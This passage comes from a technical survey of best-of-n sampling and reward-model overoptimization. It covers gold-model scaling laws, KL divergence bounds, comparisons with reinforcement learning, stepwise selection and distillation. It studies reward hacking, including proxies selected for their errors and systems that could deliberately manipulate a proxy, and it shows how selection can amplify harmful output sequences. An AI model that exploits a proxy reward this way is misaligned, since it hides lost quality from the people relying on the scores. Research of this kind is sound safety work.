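| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

The estimate is right on average for every n, but it becomes less precise as n approaches N. The top-ranked output has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate for each prompt depends on a single output. The weights can also be used to choose which outputs humans should score. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the 50 outputs that the proxy ranks highest carry 99.5% of the weight, so human judges could skip nearly all the others.

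Reading the peak off a noisy curve tends to exaggerate the decline after it, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often too high by chance. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore widens the 95% confidence interval for the drop to allow for the choice of peak, and counts a decline only when the whole widened interval lies above zero.

The source of the true scores also matters. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, whose scores predicted human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected these scores to be too optimistic for much larger n, because strong enough selection against the first reward model would exploit the second one as well.

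### Early signs of a decline

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled many solutions to each problem and used a trained verifier to choose one. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400 (about 5 nats), then began to fall. They suggested that a wider search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. For most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

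WebGPT's human evaluations stopped at n = 64, or 3.2 nats, where judges still clearly preferred the selected answers to single samples. Nakano and colleagues recommended limiting n to use computing power efficiently, not because quality fell. With a fixed amount of computing power per question, a larger model with fewer samples can do better than a smaller model with more. The best combinations they found were 4 samples for a 760-million-parameter model, 16 for a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 for a 175-billion-parameter model.

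### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the decline in detail with human judges would be very expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system for following instructions. The base distribution came from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

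To train the proxies, they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and used the WebGPT estimator to calculate the average proxy and gold scores for every n. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution.

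The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The first constant gives the initial rate of improvement, and the second determines how soon the improvement turns into a decline. Their reinforcement learning runs followed a different curve.

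The formula in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" was chosen using data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. Curves fitted to that data then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or 10 nats, which were collected only afterward. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit alone, because many formulas with two adjustable constants can fit a single rise and fall that has already been observed.

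The pattern is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can differ greatly from it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

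### Calculating the peak

The slope of the fitted curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = α/2β

The KL divergence at the peak is therefore α²/4β², and the maximum gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the value of d where the maximum occurs.) The curve returns to zero, the average score of the base distribution, at d = α/β. This is twice the value of d at the peak, so the KL divergence, d², is four times as large.

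Suppose the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The net gain then falls back to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. The table shows how much of the maximum gain remains at other points on the same curve.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 19 | 91% |
| 4 | 150 | 100% |
| 8 | 8,100 | 83% |
| 9 | 22,000 | 75% |
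| 16 | 24 million | 0% |

In this example, the curve is nearly flat around its peak, and any n from about 41 to 660 achieves at least 97% of the maximum gain. This makes the exact peak hard to measure, but missing it by a factor of two or three lowers quality only slightly. Losing the whole gain would take far more samples than anyone is likely to draw for a single prompt.

The formula log n − (n−1)/n only determines where each result belongs on the horizontal axis, so the good fit is not evidence for it. The shape of the curve is an empirical finding, and nothing in the formula implies a decline.

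What the formula leaves out is the relationship between proxy rank and true reward. Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the average true reward of outputs at proxy quantile u. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Gui and colleagues prove that V never falls if Q never falls, and that V cannot have more turning points than Q. V can therefore fall only if outputs with higher proxy scores are worse on average in some part of the ranking, usually near the top.

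The fitted curve cannot hold for every n either. It eventually falls in proportion to the KL divergence, but if gold scores are normally distributed, the earlier ceiling of √(2·KL) standard deviations limits losses as well as gains. The curve crosses that limit at a divergence at least 16 times that of the peak, or 64 nats in the example, so this doesn't matter for best-of-n in practice. The limit does rule out the unlimited loss that the curve would give if extended forever.

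### Proxy size, data and policy size

With the amount of training data fixed, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. These smooth trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely more accurate than chance and did not follow the trend.

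More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

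Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence, but no more than that, for their hypothesis that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Validation loss measures accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, which may be a poor predictor of accuracy on the highest-scoring answers.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its ordinary answers were already better. The gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy simply imitates the human demonstrations more accurately.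 They tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Ordinary noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so they treat the gap between α and the proxy score's slope as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

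"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. A reward model is trained on a limited set of examples, and selection shifts outputs toward kinds that were rare in that set. On this reading, β shrinks as reward models grow because larger ones are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

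Every answer that best-of-n selects is an ordinary sample from the policy, so an "unfamiliar" answer can only be a rare one. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 answers, of which only about 180 would be in the top 0.1% for their prompts. Most best-of-1,000 winners come from that top 0.1%. Most best-of-60,000 winners come from the top 1 in 60,000, which would include only about 3 of the training answers.

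The fit cannot confirm this explanation, because anything that eventually lowers the gold score would give a positive β. Gui and colleagues tested it more directly by changing a reward model's input while keeping the answers the same. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the Tulu reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically clear decline afterward. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

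When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual format of a question followed by an answer, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the failure. The unusual format seems to have caused most of it, which is consistent with the idea that reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs.

True reward can also fall without any unfamiliar outputs if the proxy's errors are uneven, as in the earlier example where mediocre answers had the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with true reward, then as n grows, the winner's true reward approaches the level where the spread is largest. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. In their simulations, this happened even with a proxy that had a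 rank accuracy of 83%.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores are normal in both groups, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for wrong ones. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

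n = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

This estimate gives only the approximate scale at which the decline takes over, not the best n, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose wrong answers score one point lower on average and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, their top score matches that of correct answers after about 270,000 samples. At 1.3 this takes about 260 samples, and at 1.5 only about 7.

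### Four possible curves

A rise followed by a fall is only one of the patterns that Yano and colleagues derive. The change from n = 1 to n = 2 depends on whether a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, and the result for very large n depends on which group has the higher extreme scores. The two conditions can occur in any combination:

| A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Group with the higher extreme scores | Accuracy as n grows |
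|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises steadily |
| No | Correct | Typically falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong | Typically rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong | Falls steadily |

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues had identified the same four patterns in 2025.

### Limits of a synthetic judge

A gold reward model makes the experiment affordable, but it measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. People's labels can also differ from what they really want, as when an answer merely looks right. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it omits this second source of overoptimization. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so an experiment that relies on it records a move from the right answer to a wrong one as an improvement.

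The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, and reward models tend to make similar mistakes. If a proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, the gold score won't show the quality lost by selecting them. A human judge might then see quality fall before the gold score falls.

Nearly all the results came from one set of instructions and one family of models, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT. They warned that the law might break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, a case they call adversarial Goodhart. They did not think the models in their experiments were powerful enough to do this.

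### Results with newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with more recent models. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, which let them measure best-of-n up to about 8 nats.

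Aouad and colleagues studied how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for this. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Their test could not distinguish between √(log M) and log M for that proxy, but it favored √(log M) for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

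This growth is very slow. Multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern also held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

Their theoretical explanation treats true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. A system can do no better than pick the best of those, so its gain is limited by the data as well as by the KL divergence:

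gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further selection cannot raise the ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by about 0.7 nats, the same amount that doubling n adds to the divergence. If the ceiling is a good guide to where true quality peaks, the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the training data. The fits test the height of the peak, but not its location or whether the curve around it has the form d(α − βd).

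Tests with answer keys don't need a gold model, and many show no decline in the range they cover. Gui and colleagues ran four reward models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with up to 256 answers per problem. None of the eight curves had a statistically clear decline when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. They also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public dataset covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But that dataset has only 32 answers per prompt, so it covers only the first 2.5 nats.

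Schweisthal and colleagues found much larger differences on GSM8K. They combined three base models with two ready-made reward models and drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from a single answer to best-of-256.

| Base model | OASST-RM-2.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
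| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | about +3.1 |

The two reward models have similar sizes, 1.4 and 1.7 billion parameters, so parameter count alone does not predict how well a proxy withstands selection. The gold-model experiment found a smooth trend with size, but within one family of models trained on the same data. The base model also mattered. With OASST-RM-2.1, selection helped Gemma-2-2B, but no tested value of n beat a single answer for Qwen3.5-4B. In the gold-model experiment, the two policies peaked at almost the same divergence. However, Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers from a policy like the ones they tested, while the two reward models here came from elsewhere.

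The later results support the conclusion that selecting harder on an imperfect proxy can lower true quality, but they do not establish a universal law. The decline can begin as early as the second sample, or it may not appear within the range tested. A curve fitted to one combination of policy, reward model and task should therefore not be used to predict the peak for another.

Even for the same combination, a curve that rises throughout the measured range may fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues point out that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little measurable effect until n is close to 1/δ, which also follows from the cap on rare outputs. If the reward model makes serious mistakes only in the top 1 in 100,000 outputs, they could lower the accuracy of best-of-100 by at most 0.1 percentage points, which an ordinary experiment would miss. The same mistakes could lower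 the accuracy of best-of-100,000 by as much as 63 points.

### Measuring with fewer true scores

The WebGPT estimator needs true scores for every answer in the batch, or at least for the top-ranked ones. Scoring every answer would take about 2 million judgments for 3,973 prompts with 512 answers each. The method Schweisthal and colleagues published in October 2026 needs only one true score per prompt, such as a rating from a user who saw a single answer.

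The developer first trains a model to predict true scores and uses its predictions in place of the missing scores. This gives an estimate for every n, but errors in the predictions bias it. To correct the estimate, the developer takes the difference between the true and predicted scores for the one judged answer to each prompt, multiplies it by that answer's density ratio under best-of-n, and averages the results over prompts. The developer estimates the density ratio from the answer's rank among the other samples.

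The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the prediction model is poor. For Gemma-2-2B with OASST-RM-2.1 at n = 256, predictions alone overestimated accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.8 points.

This approach loses precision at large n, because best-of-n almost always selects answers from the top of the ranking and few randomly chosen answers rank that high. At n = 256, the 3,973 judged answers carried only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST-RM-2.1, the 95% confidence intervals were 22.5 percentage points wide on average and contained the correct value only 85% of the time. The actual decline was 1.5 points, far too small to detect with that many judgments.

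## Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning and stepwise selection

If best-of-n starts to lower quality at 4 nats, the gold-model experiment suggests that 4 nats would be the wrong limit for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Gao and colleagues ran both methods against their proxies, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the true reward and to damage it.

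### Reinforcement learning in the gold-model experiment

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and changes the weights in small steps. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, as before, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants differ from those for best-of-n. The same α fitted proxy reward models of every size, so only β depended on size. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small divergences. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these fitted worse or predicted the later part of the curve less well.

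For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak. At the same multiple of its own peak divergence, reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its maximum gain.

With best-of-n, divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In the PPO runs without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

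The methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. For a given proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. The proxy score therefore seems to be a better scale than the KL divergence for comparing the methods, at least when both use the same reward model.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score stayed on the same curve. The penalty only made training settle earlier on that curve, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent versions. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

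Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. With k rounds, the gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). The formula applies anew in each round, so k rounds that each stop at their peak would give k times the maximum gain of one round. This can hold only up to some value of k, and they left testing it to later work.

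### When KL figures are comparable

KL divergence has the same definition for every method. Two KL values are comparable as distances if both are measured from the same base distribution, on the same prompts, averaged over the new distribution's outputs, and computed over whole answers instead of single tokens.

Even then, the divergence figure for best-of-n may be more reliable than the one for a trained model. The formula for best-of-n needs no measurement, but researchers have to estimate a trained model's divergence by adding up log ratios over tokens. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that the variance of such a sum grows with the length of the answer. Estimates for long chains of reasoning are therefore noisy.

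An estimated divergence can also miss changes a reader would notice at once. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared several training methods and found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. Some methods nearly doubled the average length.

Even an accurate distance does not show what the optimization did. In *CriticHack* (2026), which tests reward functions for robots, some policies ended at nearly the same distance from their starting point but had different outcomes. Each policy adds normally distributed noise to its movements, so the divergence can be calculated directly from the differences between the old and new average movements.

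Limits that hold for every distribution apply to every method. For example, no method can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. The KL divergence at which the true reward peaked for best-of-n need not be the same for other methods, because it depends on which outputs best-of-n made more likely.

### The most reward per nat

The tilted distribution, which KL-penalized training aims for, shows how little divergence a given gain in reward requires. With p(y) for the base probability of an output and r(y) for its reward, it is

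q(y) = p(y) · e^(t·r(y)) / Z

The number t sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt is optimal because of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which for any distribution s gives

t · (average reward under s) ≤ KL(s ‖ p) + log Z

Equality holds only for q, so any other distribution whose divergence from the base is no larger than q's has a lower average reward.

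In the ten-answer example, best-of-3 has an average proxy score of 7.98 and a divergence of 0.43 nats. The tilted distribution with the same divergence makes each answer 1.45 times as likely as the one scoring a point lower, and its average score is 8.03. Since the base distribution averages 5.5, best-of-3 achieves about 98% of the gain possible at that divergence.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the tilted distribution is the only optimum. They also proved that any method with nearly the same reward at the same divergence must have nearly the same distribution. If the method's average reward falls short by ε, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most t·ε. For best-of-3 in the example, this bound is about 0.02 nats.

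Yang and colleagues then studied very long answers in a simplified model, where tokens are independent and the reward is the sum of per-token rewards. If n grows exponentially with the length of the answer, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by the length, approaches zero as answers get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In practice nobody increases n exponentially with length, so the numerical checks are more informative. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n was within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats.

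Best-of-n is also an exact tilt of the base distribution, but its reward is the logarithm of the quantile u, because its density ratio n·u^(n−1) equals n·e^((n−1)·log u). In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) describe best-of-n as the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning when the reward is log u and the penalty's multiplier is 1/(n−1). The logarithm is steep near u = 0 and almost flat near u = 1, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad outputs than to find the best ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking.

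Tilting by the proxy reward itself gives the same distribution only if that reward increases linearly with log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous rewards, this happens exactly when the reward has a maximum and its distance below that maximum is exponentially distributed.

Tilting by u itself gives the highest possible win rate for a given divergence, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that best-of-n is always within one percentage point of that optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum is 67.6%.

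Best-of-n can fall further short of the highest possible average reward when high scores are more common than in a normal distribution. With an exponential distribution, best-of-64 raises the average by 3.74, while the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence of 3.17 nats raises it by 4.95. Best-of-64 therefore achieves 76% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

These results all concern the score used for selection, so a method can be close to optimal per nat of KL divergence and still select for the proxy's errors. They make Gao and colleagues' findings more surprising, because a model optimized perfectly by KL-penalized training would need no more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same average proxy reward. Real training also changes the model in ways that do not raise the reward.

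### Filtering or training

Alignment researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than filtering, which means sampling many outputs and keeping one. Supporters of filtering point out that it only returns outputs the base model wrote, while training can make a model often write outputs that the base model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning can reach outputs about 30 nats from the base distribution, and best-of-n would need more than 10^13 samples per prompt to apply that much pressure.

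In principle, filtering could find the same outputs as training. A language model gives every token some probability, unless the sampling settings discard the unlikely ones, so enough draws would eventually produce any text. The protection comes from the amount of compute that sampling takes. Defenders of training reply that best-of-e^30 is not clearly safe either, and that a cap of 10^13 on the density ratio is too high to rule out most harms. If people rate simple answers higher because they feel more confident judging them, the highest-rated answer may be simple and wrong whichever method finds it.

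Another argument for filtering applies even when filtering and training raise the proxy reward by the same amount. A network may have partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing answers that people rate highly. Training could strengthen only the second mechanism, which would make a high rating weaker evidence of truth. Filtering leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot strengthen either mechanism.

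Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-1,000 raises the average proxy reward to 3.24 and the average true reward to half of that, 1.62. Training could instead shift the two averages directly, in any combination.

| Change to the base distribution | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
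|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Tilting by the proxy | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Shifting only the proxy | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Shifting both by the same amount | 3.24 | 3.24 | 7.0 |
| Shifting them in opposite directions | 3.24 | −3.24 | 21.0 |

Two of the shifts have the same proxy reward and the same divergence, so a developer could not use either number to tell them apart. Yet one doubles the gain in true reward that selection would give, and the other removes it.

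Best-of-n and tilting give the same true reward here because both reweight outputs by proxy score alone, which leaves the average true reward at each proxy score unchanged. The ideal solution of KL-penalized training is also such a reweighting, so the argument applies to training that has no penalty or falls short of that solution. A penalty also discourages breaking a strong correlation between proxy and true reward. In the example, shifting only the proxy takes 7 nats when the correlation is 0.5 but about 28 nats when it is 0.9.

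Skeptics of the argument expect training to strengthen both mechanisms, with at most a slight preference for high ratings. The gold-model experiment gives them some support, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n had similar gold scores at similar proxy scores. But critics of training worry most about errors that only long study by a group of experts would reveal, and a gold model cannot show what those experts would conclude.

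### How far current reinforcement learning moves a model

The earlier figures of 14 and 18 nats for the 2020 summarization models measure the change over a whole summary, whereas more recent work on reasoning models measures it per token.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then gave the original and trained models the same text and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens of the answer and only slightly afterward. Training raised the probability of an opening that leads to "Okay" from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and the probability of starting with "Alright" from 4% to 58% in Qwen.

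When Wang and colleagues forced the original Olmo model to begin with its favored opening, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Much of the gain from training therefore came from making an existing way of answering more common.

The change in the openings also gives a minimum for the divergence over whole answers, about 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 for Qwen. These values are similar to the divergences of best-of-4 and best-of-8, but best-of-n would need more samples than that to change the openings as much, because it can only return an opening that appears among its samples. It would need at least 7 samples to raise an opening from 14% to 65%, as in Olmo, and at least 22 to raise one from 4% to 58%, as in Qwen.

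The true totals could be much higher. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the trained model's answers. Olmo's answers with the favored opening averaged 6,700 tokens, and at that length a divergence of 0.001 nats per token would add 6.7 nats.

The size of a token's divergence does not show whether training raised or lowered its probability. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three reasoning models with their base models on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The divergences were almost the same whether the base model or the trained model had written the text. The change in each token's log-probability did distinguish the two models' text, and the tokens that gained most were words such as "wait", "think" and "simplify". *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*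 (2025) found that training shifted a model's predictions relatively more where the model was already confident. Its figures are scaled separately for each layer and cannot be converted into nats per answer.

A model trained with a KL penalty can still lose some of the base model's range of answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with the usual penalty, or with none, lowered the share of problems that a model could solve within several attempts and made it forget earlier abilities. The usual penalty is insensitive to outputs that the model stops producing, so the paper proposes penalties that average over the base model's outputs, which push the model to keep producing them.

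### Selecting at every step

Best-of-n applies little pressure because it makes one choice per answer, and the divergence from one choice grows only with log n. A system that chooses repeatedly while it writes can apply much more pressure. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, and at each step the system drafts four continuations and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Method | Steps written | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Cap on density ratio |
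|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 whole answers | 80 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best of 80 whole answers | 1,600 | 3.4 | 80 |
| Best of 4 at each of 20 steps | 80 | 12.7 | 4^20, about 1.1 trillion |

Each choice among four options can add at most log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, of divergence, so twenty choices can add at most 12.7 nats. Selecting among whole answers would require about 900,000 of them to reach that divergence. Stepwise selection can reach it while generating only as much text as four whole answers, because four options at each of 20 steps form a tree of 4^20 possible paths, and the system discards most of them without writing them out.

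Beirami and colleagues prove a general bound for blockwise best-of-n, which chooses among n continuations of B tokens at a time:

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) · (log n − (n−1)/n)

The proof splits the divergence of the whole answer into the divergence of the first block plus the average divergence of the rest. The ordinary best-of-n bound applies to the first block, and repeating the argument for each later block gives the result. The proof makes no assumption about how the system scores unfinished answers. The average is over the selected answers, so a scorer that favors long answers raises the bound because those answers have more blocks.

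Smaller blocks allow more pressure. With n = 4, the upper bound on divergence for a 1,000-token answer is 12.7 nats with blocks of 50 tokens and 64 nats with blocks of 10. The true divergence may be far lower, because short continuations are often identical, which leaves no choice to make. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise selection generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

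The weaker cap matters most for harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose each of the 20 steps has two equally likely options, and an answer is harmful only if it follows the harmful option every time. The base model produces such an answer about once in a million attempts. If the reward model always scores the harmful option higher, best-of-4 at each step selects it with probability 15/16, and the full harmful sequence appears 28% of the time. Best-of-80 over whole answers would return that sequence at most 0.008% of the time.

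MIRI warns that Taylor's quantilizer has the same weakness. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each of 20 steps separately instead of choosing a whole plan, its cap rises from 10 to 10^20. To keep an overall cap of 10, it would have to use q = 0.89 at each step, discarding only the lowest-scoring 11% of options.

The factors do not always multiply. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-million base probability of causing harm, regardless of what happened before it. Best-of-4 then raises the probability to at most four in a million per step, and at most 80 in a million over all 20 steps. The danger comes from sequences of fairly ordinary choices that rarely occur together.

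### Training a model to reproduce best-of-n

Selection can also compound across rounds of training. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the answers that best-of-16 would select, then applies best-of-16 to the new model. If the training is perfect, an answer from the new model scores at or below quantile u of the original model's answers with probability u^16. The best of 16 such answers does so with probability (u^16)^16, or u^256, which is the distribution for best-of-256 from the original model. Each perfect round multiplies n by 16, so four rounds equal best-of-65,536.

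After four rounds, the divergence from the original model is 10.1 nats, about the same as in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues, but no round draws more than 16 samples per prompt. Each round moves the model 1.8 nats from the previous version, and the four divergences sum to only 7.3 nats. A developer who measured each round against the last and added the results would therefore underestimate the total change.

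Researchers call such training distillation. The simplest version trains the model to imitate the best answer in each batch, but Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that this brought only marginal improvement. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst answer. It trains the model so that the gap in log-probability between the best and worst answers matches the gap that best-of-n would produce. Training on the gap alone tended to produce very long responses, because the model could reach the target gap while making both answers less likely. Adding imitation of the best answers prevented this.

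The BoNBoN paper tested its method with batches of eight answers on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of the resulting models won about 85% of comparisons with the original, close to the 89% that best-of-8 achieves in theory. The same reward model was used to choose the training answers and judge the results, so the test measured how well the model copied best-of-8 but could not detect overoptimization.

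BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, repeats distillation many times with a small n. In its practical version, the model learns from the better of two answers from a slightly older copy of itself, and the copy is gradually updated toward the model as training proceeds. Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Gemma 7B. BOND achieved a higher reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths, and BOND's reward kept rising as training continued.

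That steady rise was in the score being optimized. With perfect distillation, seven rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-128, and eight rounds to best-of-256. In the earlier example where the true reward peaks at about 150 samples, it would start to fall between the seventh and eighth rounds, even though the system never compared more than two answers at once.

Selecting again after training adds to the total optimization pressure. If a developer perfectly distills best-of-64 and then uses best-of-16 in the product, the result is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model. The final selection adds 1.8 nats measured from the trained model, but the product is 5.9 nats from the original, and a harmful answer could be up to 1,024 times as likely as it was before training.

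## Choosing n and the selection rule

A developer who selects among samples has to decide how many to draw and how to pick one. Two recent theoretical papers disagree about whether picking the highest-scoring sample is a good rule. Both consider a single prompt and a method that can only sample from the base distribution and score those samples.

### Best-of-n judged by average true reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with a better policy that the developer would like to match. The regret is the difference between their average true rewards. They assume the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and a known maximum R. They measure the proxy's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and true rewards over the base model's outputs.

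How hard it is to match the better policy depends on what they call coverage, which differs from the pass@k coverage discussed earlier. Their coefficient C is the density ratio of the better policy to the base policy, averaged over the better policy's outputs. If the better policy draws only from the best 1% of base outputs, each is 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so C = 100.

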